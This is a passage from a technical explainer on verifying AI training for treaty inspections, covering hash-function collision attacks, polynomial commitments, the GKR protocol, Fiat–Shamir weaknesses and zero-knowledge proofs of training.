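SHA-256 scrambles each block of input in 64 steps, and cryptanalysts measure progress by how many steps they can break in reduced versions. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* reports a collision that took 1.2 hours on 64 processor threads, three steps past the 2013 record. Progress then sped up. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*, reached 35 steps in practice for both SHA-256 and SHA-512. In June 2026, a follow-up, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, reduced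 the work for a 36-step SHA-256 collision to 2⁵⁸·¹ evaluations. A thousand machines each performing a billion evaluations a second could finish that in about four days.

The computation required rises steeply after that. The same paper's attack on 38 steps of SHA-256 has a complexity of 2¹⁰⁴·³, and its method doesn't give a useful attack on 39. The paper also gives an attack on 39 of SHA-512's 80 steps, with a complexity of 2¹⁷⁸. Second preimages look even harder to find. The related problem of finding an input for a given hash has practical solutions for far fewer steps, as the title of *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) indicates.

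SHA-3, a newer standard with a different design, has a wider security margin. Its designers, the Keccak Team, say that the best collision attack reaches six of its 24 rounds. Researchers are still studying attacks on five rounds, and *Refining Probabilistic-Linearization TIDA for 5-Round SHA3-384 Collision Attacks* (Yan, Bao and Li, 2026) revises the estimate of how much computation one takes. The Keccak Team offers 12-round versions that run twice as fast, but B has no reason to accept their smaller margin, because reading the petabyte takes longer than hashing it.

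AI models have made unpublished cryptographic discoveries more plausible. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are not publishing their methods. The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms. Three days earlier, US agencies had said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), while the NSA (2026) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography.

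According to Anthropic, the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. That is mildly reassuring about hash functions, because one of those standards, SLH-DSA, builds digital signatures almost entirely from SHA-2 or SHA-3. But SLH-DSA is designed not to rely on collision resistance, which a hash tree needs. A state negotiating with the United States would also notice that the US government now knows of weaknesses that other governments can only guess at.

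Jean-Philippe Aumasson, a cryptographer who helped design BLAKE3, argued in July that language models won't find practical collisions in the hash functions SHA-3 or BLAKE3 (*LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, 2026). A main reason he gives is their lack of mathematical structure. BLAKE3, for example, is a long series of additions, rotations and bitwise operations that don't combine into a simpler description an attacker could use. He adds that most attacks on such functions follow one well-explored method, which tracks how small differences in the input spread. He makes an exception for algebraic hash functions such as Poseidon, which have more structure.

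His argument is persuasive for SHA-3 but a little less so for SHA-2, because in 2026 automated search tools helped researchers attack several more steps with the method he describes as well explored. Even so, the best published collision attack on SHA-256 falls 26 steps short of the full 64. A cautious treaty could require two trees over the same data, one with SHA-512 and one with SHA3-512, and make A open every piece in both. A would then need a pair of pieces that collide in both functions, and the second tree would take only a few hundred more core-hours.

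A should also deliver the root in a form that A can't later disown. A digital signature would depend on other algorithms, some of which quantum computers threaten. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing the threatened ones. A 256-bit root is only 64 characters in hexadecimal, so the two sides could instead write it on a sheet of paper and sign that.

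### Binding one hidden piece

Some hash functions bind even a prover with unlimited computing power, but only at one position. Hubáček and Wichs introduced these somewhere statistically binding hashes in 2015. B picks a position i and makes a public hashing key that depends on i but hides it from any efficient algorithm. Any digest that A computes with the key determines piece i, so A cannot open that piece in two ways, however much computing power it has.

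A simple version uses encryption that lets anyone add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones. B's key contains an encrypted 1 for position i and an encrypted 0 for every other position. A multiplies each item by the ciphertext for its position and adds the results to get the digest. If the items are 3, 5, 2 and 7 and B has chosen the third position, the digest is an encryption of 3·0 + 5·0 + 2·1 + 7·0 = 2. A ciphertext can decrypt to only one value, so the digest fixes the third item as 2. In this version the key is as long as the list of items, and B needs every item to check the digest. Tree versions shorten both the key and the data B needs for the check by using an encrypted choice between left and right at each level.

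An efficient A is also bound at every other position. Suppose A could open position 5 in two ways when B's key hides position 9. A could not do this if the key hid position 5, because binding there would be unconditional. A's success or failure would therefore reveal information about the hidden position, which the key is supposed to conceal.

Theorists can use this property to prove that a false claim about a long computation fails. They move the hidden position from step to step and treat the data at each step as unconditionally fixed. Ben-David uses a variant, the somewhere extractable hash, which also lets the holder of a secret key read the hidden piece from the digest. Such tools let a verifier that holds only a digest of its input check a computation of t steps in time that grows with a power of log t.

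Statistical binding at one position doesn't give B unconditional soundness for the whole dataset. By the counting argument, a one-megabyte digest can fix at most one megabyte of D against an A with unlimited computing power. Soundness for the rest of D, all but a billionth of it, depends on the encryption. If A could break the encryption, it would learn i from the key, leave that piece alone and change the others. B would also have to guess in January which piece it will want to see in June.

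Ben-David's construction also relies on assumptions that inspire less confidence than those behind SHA-256. It needs either learning with errors, a problem about lattices, or one of two assumptions related to discrete logarithms. A large quantum computer would defeat both of the latter. In late November 2026, Anthropic said that new results from one of its models "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", according to Matishak and Martin. Plain learning with errors doesn't use the extra structure, but the announcement shows how quickly opinions about such problems can shift.

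### Trees over long proofs

Holographic proofs fail if the prover can change the long proof string after hearing the questions. Joe Kilian solved this with a hash tree in 1992. B sends A a random hash function. A writes out the proof string, builds a tree over it and sends the root. B then names random positions, and A opens them. The tree can replace the two isolated machines described earlier, but only if the prover can't find hash collisions.

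For a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the string would have at least 10²⁷ symbols. The tree over it would have 90 levels, so each opened symbol would come with 2,880 bytes of hashes. If three symbols are enough to expose a false claim half the time, 40 repetitions take 120 openings and about 350 kilobytes. But A would need about 32 billion core-years just to hash the string.

In 1994, Silvio Micali used the Fiat–Shamir transformation to remove the conversation by letting a hash of the root pick the positions. A can retry in private, so a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰ would let A cheat after about 2⁴⁰ attempts. Reducing the error to 2⁻¹²⁸ takes 384 openings, or 1.1 megabytes. The security proof also treats the hash function as perfectly random. Chung and colleagues warn that this is unsound in general, because some protocols are secure with a perfectly random function but insecure with any real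 one.

B has to read the whole input in both protocols, so D can't be the input. A can instead make the root the input and prove that it knows a dataset that has this root and meets the rule. D is then part of the evidence, and B never reads it. But the computation now includes building the tree, which for one petabyte means applying SHA-256's inner function about 1.6 × 10¹³ times. At roughly 25,000 multiplications each, that adds 4 × 10¹⁷ multiplications to the proof. Designers often switch to Poseidon or a similar function because it needs far fewer multiplications, but they give up some of the protection that Aumasson attributes to a lack of structure.

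Adding the tree to the circuit doesn't help with GKR. At the end of the protocol, B would still have to check a value of the multilinear extension of the circuit's input, which would still contain D. Opening a few pieces of the tree isn't enough to check that value. Suppose B holds the toy root 73, and the protocol ends with the false claim that the extension has the value 41 at (2, 3). A opens the first three items, 3, 5 and 2, which together contribute −17. The fourth item has weight 6, so the claim would be true if that item were 42. B can't rule this out until A opens the fourth item and shows that it is 7.

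Practically every item in a petabyte has a nonzero weight, so B would have to open all 10⁹ pieces and read all of D. To avoid that, A has to commit to the polynomial itself in a way that lets A prove its value at any point B picks. Some schemes do this with hash trees and no other cryptography.

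## Using a polynomial commitment to answer the last question

The GKR protocol ends with a question about a weighted sum of all the items in D. A can't answer it by opening a few pieces of a hash tree, but a polynomial commitment lets A answer it with a short proof. To commit, A turns the multilinear extension f̃ of its data into a short string C. To open C at a point r, A computes the value v = f̃(r) and a proof π. To check the opening, B needs only C, r, v and π. The scheme is binding if no efficient prover can find proofs that B accepts for two different values with the same C and r.

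As in *FairZK*, the prover sends a polynomial commitment to the data before the verifier draws any random numbers. When GKR reaches its final claim, about the value of the data's polynomial at a random point, the prover opens the commitment at that point. The verifier therefore doesn't have to read the data or keep a fingerprint of it.

The prover must commit to the data before it learns the point. In the earlier example with the data 3, 5, 2 and 7, the cheating prover had to defend the false claim f̃(2, 3) = 41. If it had learned the point first, it could have committed to 3, 5, 2 and 42 instead, and the claim would have been true of the committed data.

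### Where the statistical guarantee ends

Suppose A has committed to some data and makes a false claim about them. B can accept for only two reasons. Either one of B's random challenges turned the false claim into a true one, or the final claim is still false and A opened C to a wrong value. Therefore

Pr[B accepts] ≤ ε_GKR + ε_open(T),

where T is the amount of computation A can do. The first term is GKR's own soundness error, which doesn't depend on T. The second term does depend on T. Cryptographers believe that it is negligible for any feasible computation. For an A with unlimited computing power it is practically 1, because a short string fits many datasets.

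Every layer of GKR therefore keeps its statistical guarantee, but the whole protocol is only an argument. A prover that can forge a single opening can claim any output, pass every check in a billion layers as the cheater in the earlier table did, and then forge the opening at the end.

According to *Linear Prover IOPs in Log Star Rounds* (Athamnah, Ron-Zewi and Rothblum, 2025), designers build essentially all short arguments by starting with a proof that needs no assumption and then applying a cryptographic "compiler" to it. Families of polynomial commitments differ in how much they rely on the compiler.

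### From vSQL to current systems

In 2017, Zhang, Genkin and colleagues combined GKR with a polynomial commitment in vSQL, a system for checking database queries. A customer uploads a database, keeps a commitment to its multilinear extension, and later asks the server to prove that its query answers are correct. The server can also commit to extra inputs of its own, which shortens many circuits. For instance, a circuit can take y from the server and check that xy = 1, instead of computing 1/x with about a hundred multiplications.

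vSQL's commitment needed a trusted setup, in which someone generates a secret and then destroys it. Hyrax (2018) avoided this by relying on ordinary discrete logarithms, at the price of slower checks. Libra (2019) kept the setup but reduced the prover's time to a constant multiple of the circuit's size, and hid the data by adding small random polynomials to the prover's messages. A year later, Virgo kept Libra's fast prover and replaced the commitment with one built from error-correcting codes and hash trees.

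Many recent systems have followed Virgo, often using fields of about 31 bits, which suit ordinary processors. Google's Longfellow library, released in 2025, combines a GKR-style protocol with a hash-based commitment to let people prove facts such as their age from a digital identity document. Commitments with a trusted setup are still common in blockchains, where proofs of a few dozen bytes save money.

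### Kate–Zaverucha–Goldberg commitments

Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg published their scheme, usually called KZG, in 2010. It uses a group of points on an elliptic curve. Here [x] denotes the sum of x copies of a fixed starting point. Anyone can compute [x + y] from [x] and [y], but recovering x from [x] means solving the discrete logarithm problem. Some curves also have a pairing, an operation that lets anyone test whether ab = cd from the points [a], [b], [c] and [d].

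The setup picks a secret number s, publishes [1], [s], [s²] and so on up to [sᴺ], and destroys s. To commit to a polynomial f(X) = Σ f_i Xⁱ, A computes

C = Σ f_i · [sⁱ] = [f(s)].

To prove that f(r) = v, A divides f(X) − v by X − r. The division leaves no remainder exactly when f(r) = v. A sends π = [q(s)], where q is the quotient, and B uses the pairing to check that

f(s) − v = q(s) · (s − r).

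C is in effect a secret fingerprint of the data at the point s, except that A can compute it without learning s.

In 2013, Papamanthou, Shi and Tamassia extended the scheme to polynomials in several variables, with one quotient for each variable. For the four data values and the point (2, 3),

f̃(z₁, z₂) − 25 = (z₁ − 2)(3z₂ − 1) + (z₂ − 3) · 8.

The quotients are 3z₂ − 1 and 8. Suppose the secret point is (10, 20) and the arithmetic is modulo 97. The commitment then hides f̃(10, 20) = 51, and the proof hides the quotients' values, 59 and 8. B's check compares 51 − 25 = 26 with 8 × 59 + 17 × 8 = 608, which is also 26 modulo 97.

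If A knew the secret point, it could prove the false value 41. It would need two numbers a and b with 8a + 17b = 51 − 41 = 10 modulo 97, such as a = 59 and b = 47. Finding them takes one division, as with a fingerprint whose point has leaked.

Without the secret, a false opening would break the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption. If A could prove both v and v′ at r, with proofs π and π′, subtracting the two checks would give

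(π − π′) / (v′ − v) = [1/(s − r)].

The assumption is that nobody can efficiently compute such a point from the published powers of s, even if they can choose r. This assumption is stronger than assuming that discrete logarithms are hard, and it becomes less safe as the setup string gets longer. Jung Hee Cheon showed in 2006 how to use the extra powers to find s. With 2²⁸ of them, in a curve group of about 2²⁵⁵ points, the work can fall from about 2¹²⁷ steps to 2¹¹⁴. To be sure that A has a polynomial that matches C, B must also assume something about how A can produce points on the curve.

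The setup also requires trust in the people who create it. More than 140,000 participants contributed to the ceremony that produced Ethereum's KZG setup. Each of them multiplied the secret s by a random number, so nobody knows the result as long as at least one participant deleted theirs. States A and B could hold a ceremony between themselves. B's contribution would protect B against false openings by A. A should also contribute, because if B alone knew s, it could forge an opening of A's commitment and accuse A in front of the treaty's other members.

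A large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to find s from the published point [s]. That would break every commitment made with that setup, including old ones, so KZG has to remain secure for as long as anyone relies on the commitment. A hash tree is safer in this respect, since collisions found later don't help A open an honestly computed root to different data.

### Encoding the data and checking random columns

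Hash-based schemes need no secret. One such scheme arranges the data in a grid and extends each row with an error-correcting code. It then hashes each column and builds a hash tree over these hashes, and the root of the tree is the commitment.

The first row holds 3 and 5, and the second holds 2 and 7. A can encode each row with a Reed–Solomon code, which treats the row's entries as values of a polynomial and adds further values of the same polynomial. Two values determine a straight line, so the first row lies on 3 + 2X and the second on 2 + 5X.

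| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row, encoded | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Second row, encoded | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| True combined row | 1 | 9 | 17 | 25 |
| Cheater's combined row | 1 | 79 | 60 | 41 |

In the multilinear extension, each item's weight is its row weight times its column weight. At (2, 3), the row weights are −1 and 2, and the column weights are −2 and 3. A multiplies each row by its weight, adds the results, and sends B the combined row (1, 9). B multiplies its entries by the column weights and adds them to get −2 + 27 = 25.

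B still has to check that (1, 9) came from the committed rows. It encodes (1, 9) itself, which gives 1, 9, 17 and 25, and asks A to open a random column. If B picks position 2, A opens 7 and 12, and B confirms that −7 + 2 × 12 = 17.

To support its claim of 41, the cheater could send (1, 79), since −2 + 3 × 79 leaves remainder 41. Encoding this row gives 1, 79, 60 and 41, which agrees with the true combined row only at position 0. Three of the four columns would expose the lie. (The last entry in each combined row equals the claimed value only because the second coordinate of B's point happens to be 3.)

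A could also cheat earlier by committing to rows that aren't codewords. B guards against this with a proximity test, asking A for a second combination of the rows, this time with random weights, and checking it against the same columns. If any row is far from every codeword, the random combination will probably be far from every codeword too, and B will see this in the columns.

Once the columns are fixed, all these checks have statistical guarantees. Only the hash tree over the columns depends on an assumption, collision resistance. In the terms Athamnah and colleagues use, the unconditional part is an interactive oracle proof, in which the prover sends long strings and the verifier reads a few symbols of each, and the hash tree is the compiler that turns this proof into a computationally sound argument.

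### How many columns B must check

As with random samples of documents, k random columns all miss an error in a fraction δ of the positions with probability (1 − δ)^k. The δ that B can rely on depends on a theorem about codes called a proximity gap. Under this theorem, if one row differs from every codeword in at least a fraction δ of the positions, nearly all random combinations of the rows do too.

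In 2020, Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues proved this for Reed–Solomon codes up to the Johnson bound, 1 − √ρ, where ρ is the share of each codeword that carries data (1/4 for a code that makes the data four times as long). They conjectured that it held almost up to 1 − ρ, and many designers chose their parameters based on that conjecture.

| Basis for the estimate | δ | Columns for an error of 2⁻¹²⁸ |
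|---|---|---|
| Half the code's minimum distance | 37.5% | 189 |
| Johnson bound | 50% | 128 |
| 2020 conjecture | 75% | 64 |

In November 2025, Diamond and Gruen, and separately Crites and Stewart, showed that the conjecture is false in its strongest form. Their counterexamples lie very close to the 75% limit and don't give a cheating prover a practical attack. Weaker conjectures that stop somewhat short of the limit survived. In the same month, Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues published a better theorem for the range up to the Johnson bound. The number of random weights for which the test can fail now grows in proportion to the length of the code rather than to its square.

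A designer who relied on the conjecture can get provable security instead by checking twice as many columns. In December 2025, the Ethereum Foundation set developers of blockchain proof systems a target of 128 bits of provable security by the end of 2026. B should ask for the same, since the larger proof is almost no extra burden for B.

### Lattice commitments

A lattice commitment represents the data as a long vector x of small numbers. The commitment is Mx modulo some number q, where M is a public random matrix with far fewer rows than columns. If A could open it to two different vectors x and x′, then M(x − x′) would be zero modulo q. Finding a short nonzero vector with this property is the short integer solution problem, which researchers believe is hard even for quantum computers. The numbers must be small because linear algebra would otherwise quickly find a second opening. Setup involves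 no secret, and proofs are shorter than with hash trees. Greyhound (Nguyen and Seiler, 2024) has 53-kilobyte opening proofs for polynomials with about a billion coefficients.

Efficient versions give M a repeating algebraic structure, which may also help an attacker. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's results, describes a new quantum attack on some of these structured problems. For a fixed number of blocks of size n, the attack's running time grows only as n^O(log n). Even so, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest parameter sets in the NIST standards. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and none on lattices without the extra structure.

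CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. The problems CIRG names are versions of learning with errors, which is closely related to the problem behind lattice commitments, so there is good reason to treat the security of the structured schemes as unsettled.

CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and GKR makes this easy. If two commitment schemes work in the same field, A can commit to D under both and open both at the same final point. To get a false claim accepted, A would then have to forge an opening in each scheme.

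### Committing to one petabyte

At 31 bytes per field element, a petabyte has about 3.2 × 10¹³ elements. A single KZG commitment to all of them would take only 48 bytes but would need a setup string of 1.5 petabytes, longer than D itself.

A can avoid this by arranging the elements in 120,000 rows of 2²⁸ and committing to each row with the same 13-gigabyte setup string. The row commitments take 5.8 megabytes. At the end of GKR, B multiplies each row commitment by its row's weight and adds the results, which gives a commitment to the combined row. A then opens that commitment with 28 curve points, or 1.3 kilobytes. Assuming 12 curve additions per element at half a microsecond each, committing takes about 54,000 core-hours.

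Suppose the commitment is hash-based and uses seven-byte elements, and the code makes the data four times as long. A then has to produce and hash 4.6 petabytes of encoded data. Hashing takes about 1,300 core-hours at one gigabyte per second, and encoding takes about 3,600 more at the billion multiplications per second assumed earlier.

If the grid has many rows and columns, the combined row and the opened columns are both long, so B has to receive gigabytes at the end. A better arrangement uses only 16 rows. A commits to the long combined row with a new tree instead of sending it, then repeats the process on that row. After nine rounds, about two thousand elements are left, and A can send those directly. With 128 columns checked in each round, the whole opening comes to about 1.4 megabytes.

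The first code has about 2⁴⁵ positions, so the improved proximity theorem makes a large difference. If B draws its weights from a field with 2¹²⁷ elements, the theorem lowers the bound on the test's failure probability from roughly 2⁻³⁷ to roughly 2⁻⁸², ignoring constant factors.

| For one petabyte | KZG | Codes and hash trees | Lattices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Strong Diffie–Hellman | Collision resistance | Short integer solution |
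| Setup | Secret that someone must destroy | None | Public random matrix |
| Size of commitment | 5.8 MB | 32 bytes | Depends on the scheme |
| Size of opening proof | 1.3 kB | 1.4 MB | 53 kB for a billion elements (Greyhound) |
| Prover's work to commit | 54,000 core-hours | 5,000 core-hours | Mostly matrix multiplication |
| Large quantum computer | Finds the setup secret | Finds collisions somewhat faster | No practical attack known |

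At an assumed five cents per core-hour, committing to the petabyte costs about $2,700 with KZG and $250 with hash trees. Storing 4.6 petabytes of encoded data until the opening adds to the hash-tree cost, though A can recompute parts of the data instead of storing them. Either sum is trivial for a state that has just trained a large model, so the choice between them shouldn't depend on cost.

A still has to process the full petabyte for each opening, but most of this work comes in the first rounds, when the string is longest. Athamnah and colleagues take advantage of this in a related protocol, which starts in a small field and doubles the field's size each time the problem halves. The prover's total work is therefore proportional to the length of the data. The soundness error is constant, so the two sides have to repeat the protocol to reduce it.

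### Discoveries in late 2026

Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported in November that Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, had reduced the computation needed to forge 1024-bit RSA signatures and to factor 1024-bit RSA keys. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, says one forgery takes four billion queries and mentions a 3.5-fold reduction in computation. According to Kovacs, keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

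None of the three families in the table uses RSA. A few other polynomial commitments, such as DARK (2020), can work modulo the product of two secret primes, and anyone who factors that product can open them falsely. The findings would affect only a version with a 1024-bit modulus, which a careful designer wouldn't choose. They are more relevant to ageing inspection equipment that signs its records with 1024-bit keys.

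KZG is more exposed to the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the US government. In its advisory of 2 December, the NSA tells operators to look for algorithms it hasn't approved, and lists pairing-based cryptography among the examples. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He adds that most pairing-based systems use groups of about that size. BLS12-381, the curve used for Ethereum's KZG commitments, has a group order of 255 bits despite its name. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the agencies mention no breakthrough in quantum hardware.

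Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. Earlier NSA guidance already called for the larger P-384 curve and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits, so he would expect the same choices in the new advisory with or without an attack. Matishak and Martin also note that the guidance doesn't describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed the discovery is new and valid but said it poses no immediate threat.

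Hurst is right that the public wording doesn't settle the question, but B still has to choose a scheme. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests some urgency. A KZG commitment can fail long after A made it, and a state that already knew of an attack on the curve could forge openings today. Hash trees avoid that risk and add only about a megabyte to the proof, so a new treaty should use them.

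### Removing the conversation

GKR and the openings both need random challenges from B. The Fiat–Shamir transformation (1986) replaces these with hashes, so that any number of verifiers can check the proof later. B then has to trust that the hash function's outputs are as good as random challenges for this particular protocol, a new assumption separate from the one behind the commitment.

Since A can retry messages in private, the protocol also needs a stronger property that Athamnah and colleagues call round-by-round soundness, which limits the chance of a lucky challenge in each round. The weakest round in the training circuit uses the polynomial of degree 60 and has an error of about 2⁻¹²¹ in the field with 2¹²⁷ − 1 elements. If A can compute 2⁸⁰ hashes, the error rises to about 2⁻⁴¹, so a non-interactive proof should use a larger field.

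The rounds still take time when A computes the challenges itself, because it can't start a round until it has hashed the previous one. Athamnah and colleagues describe this as a major bottleneck on graphics processors, which are fast only when they do many things at once. Their protocol needs at most about 2 log\* S rounds plus a constant, where log\* S is the number of times one has to take the logarithm, starting from S, before the result is at most 1. For 10²⁷ operations, log\* S is 5. The protocol suits computations that repeat one step many times, as training does, but the researchers don't claim that it is practical. Protocols of this type also usually make the prover commit to the value of every gate in the circuit, whereas GKR needs a commitment only to the input.

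A more serious problem came to light in January 2025, when Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that a standard argument, GKR with a commitment to the prover's input, fails with every real hash function. For any hash function, they could construct a circuit and a proof the verifier would accept, even though the output it claims for the circuit is wrong. Previously, only artificial protocols were known to fail this way.

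The attack works because a circuit can compute the same hash function that produces the challenges. Suppose a circuit has two outputs, y₀ and y₁, and A claims that both are 0. B's first challenge is a random point r, at which it compares the multilinear extension of the claimed outputs with that of the true ones. The true extension has the value

(1 − r)y₀ + r·y₁.

Under Fiat–Shamir, r is a hash of messages that include the commitment to A's input. A can build a circuit that computes this commitment from the input, hashes it to get r, and outputs y₀ = r and y₁ = r − 1. These are never both 0, but the extension at r is (1 − r)r + r(r − 1) = 0, which matches A's claim that both outputs are 0. From then on A is proving a true statement, so it can follow the honest procedure through every layer and open the commitment truthfully, without finding a collision or breaking any other assumption.

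With live challenges this fails, because A has to fix the circuit and the input before B draws r.

The attack affects circuits that the prover can influence and that are deep enough to compute both the commitment and the challenge hash. Khovratovich and colleagues also showed how to turn any circuit into another that computes the same function but lets A prove any output, so B can't detect a rigged circuit by testing it on sample inputs. Some variants work even if the circuit's author doesn't know which hash function the protocol will use, but they need very deep circuits or further assumptions. Treaty circuits could easily be deep enough. One that recomputes a hash tree over D already contains a hash function, and a training circuit with a billion layers has room for many.

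B can make the attack harder by writing the circuit itself, or by having its own experts derive it from the text of the treaty. Designers can also choose a challenge hash that takes more layers to compute than the circuit has, which works for shallow rule checks but not for a training run. In 2025, Arnon and Yogev proposed a modified transformation designed to resist these self-referential attacks. More simply, B can send a random key for the challenge hash after A has fixed the circuit and the commitment. The circuit then can't predict r, because the key didn't exist when A built it, but A can still retry messages in private.

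Companies use Fiat–Shamir because they have many verifiers, often offline, but an inspection has only one, B, which can be present to send challenges live. Checking D against the rule with live challenges would take an estimated 20 minutes and would protect B from both the private retries and the self-referential circuits. For a full training run, B would have to keep a device next to A's machines for about two weeks, but the device would never need access to D.

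## Building a proof of training on committed data

Once A has committed to D, it can try to prove that it obtained its model's weights by running the declared training procedure on D. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao et al., 2025) calls this verifiable training and distinguishes it from verifiable testing, which covers a score on a test set, and verifiable inference, which covers a single output. Some recent systems with "training" or "provenance" in their names prove much less than verifiable training, so B should check exactly what a system proves before looking at its running times.

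### The procedure

| Step | What B holds afterwards | What B must assume |
|---|---|---|
| A commits to D and the initial weights | Two commitments | The commitments are binding |
| A and B fix the batch order and other random choices | A public seed | A couldn't choose the seed |
| Designers write one training step as a circuit | The circuit | The circuit leaves out no check |
| A proves each step | A commitment to the weights after each step, with a proof | Binding, and a sound challenge hash if B doesn't send live challenges |
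| A joins the proofs | One proof and the last commitment | A couldn't have found a false proof of an earlier step |
| A opens the final weights | The weights, or proven answers about them | Binding |

The initial weights need as much care as the data, because A could train a model on forbidden documents, commit to the result as its "initial" weights, and then honestly prove a short run on D. To prevent this, A and B can generate the initial weights from the public seed. If A starts from an existing model instead, B needs a proof for that model too.

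The order of the batches also affects the result. If A chose the seed that sets this order, it could try many seeds and keep the model it liked best, so the two sides should generate the seed together, after A has committed to D and before training starts. Each step's proof must then show that the batch contains the items the seed selects. For a model that already exists, B has to accept whatever seed A used.

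### Writing a training step in field arithmetic

AI chips compute with floating-point numbers, which they round after each operation. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the results can vary with the hardware, the compiler and the rounding mode, so B has no unique record to check against. The usual solution is fixed-point arithmetic, which represents 1.7, for example, as the integer 17 with a scale of 10.

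Suppose a model has a single weight w = 2.0 and predicts wx. For the training example x = 3, y = 5, it predicts 6, so the error is 1 and the gradient is 3. With a learning rate of 1/10, the new weight is 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7. In fixed-point form, the circuit has to divide 30 by 10 and subtract the quotient from 20. A supplies a quotient z and a remainder r, and the circuit checks that 30 = 10z + r, with r between 0 and 9.

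The correct values are z = 3 and r = 0. But if the circuit works modulo 97, A can also supply z = 12 and r = 7, because 10 × 12 + 7 = 127, which leaves remainder 30 when divided by 97. The new weight would then be 0.8 instead of 1.7. To prevent this, the circuit must also check that z is at most 8, so that 10z + r is at most 89 and stays below 97. Melissaris and colleagues add such range checks for every intermediate value and warn that the same weakness can affect other systems for proving machine learning.

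Neural networks also use functions that addition and multiplication don't express easily. One of the most common, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. In *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the prover supplies the absolute value Z′ of each input Z and a bit S that is 1 if Z is positive. The verifier then checks that Z = Z′(2S − 1), that the output is Z′S, and that the gradient passed back is the incoming gradient times S. For Z = −3, the prover supplies Z′ = 3 and S = 0, so the output is 0. The verifier uses a random number to combine the three checks into one.

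Signs, quotients and remainders like these are hints. A can compute them easily, but D doesn't contain them, so A has to commit to them separately.

Alternatively, both sides can round. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adapts GKR to finite-precision complex numbers. Its verifier accepts outputs very close to the exact result and, with high probability, rejects those further away than a chosen tolerance. The guarantee is statistical if the verifier can read the input.

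The protocol of Das and colleagues doesn't yet suit training. The precision they prove sufficient grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth. For a single training step with a thousand layers, their formula gives about four million bits per number, ignoring constant factors. The protocol also compares the output with the exact result. A's chips round to 16 bits or fewer, so after a million steps an honestly trained model could be far from the exact one. Checking each step separately would avoid that problem, but A could then push the weights slightly in a direction of its choice at every step while staying within the tolerance.

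### Proving and joining the steps

If A commits to the weights after each step, it doesn't have to prove the steps in order. The proof for step 500 connects the commitment made before that step to the one made after it, so A can prove all the steps in parallel, and the number of rounds no longer depends on the depth of the whole run.

zkDL takes this further by stacking. Suppose a run contains N matrix products of the same shape, spread over many layers and steps. Sun and colleagues treat them as one larger table with an extra index and run a single sum-check over it. The extra index adds about log₂ N rounds, or 20 for a million products. The prover has to commit to the inputs, outputs and gradients around every ReLU, because only these commitments connect one layer with the next. Sun and colleagues use Pedersen commitments arranged as in Hyrax, which depend on discrete logarithms. For a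 network with eight layers and just over 10 million weights, a GPU produced the proof for one step on a batch of 64 images in under a second.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that joins the steps by recursion. After each step, the prover commits to the new weights and uses a GKR-style protocol to prove that the step was correct and that the verifier would accept the proof for all earlier steps. The last proof therefore covers the whole run, and its size doesn't depend on the number of steps. Kaizen's polynomial commitments let the prover merge several openings, which keeps the recursive part small. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that Kaizen is 43 times as fast as generic recursion.

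Kaizen was tested on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, using batches of 16. According to the preprint, proving each step took 22 minutes, and the proof was 1.36 megabytes and took 103 milliseconds to verify. The later published figures are 882 seconds, 1.63 megabytes and 130 milliseconds. *ai auditing*, a set of slides, also lists proving times of 193 seconds for LeNet and 474 seconds for AlexNet, two other image classifiers.

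One pass over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark dataset, would take Kaizen 3,125 steps and 32 days of proving. zkDL, which uses larger batches, would take 782 steps and at most 13 minutes, though the networks and hardware differ.

Recursion, like claims about a digest, needs knowledge soundness. For any argument, there are proofs of false claims that the verifier would accept, so B has to be confident that A couldn't have found one. The circuit must also recompute the hashes that produced the earlier proof's challenges. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov could construct GKR proofs of false claims because their circuit computed its own challenge hash.

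A state may not need recursion. If each of a million steps had its own proof the size of Kaizen's, B would receive 1.6 terabytes of proofs and could check them all in 36 hours. Recursion is more useful to a company whose customers want to check a proof on a phone.

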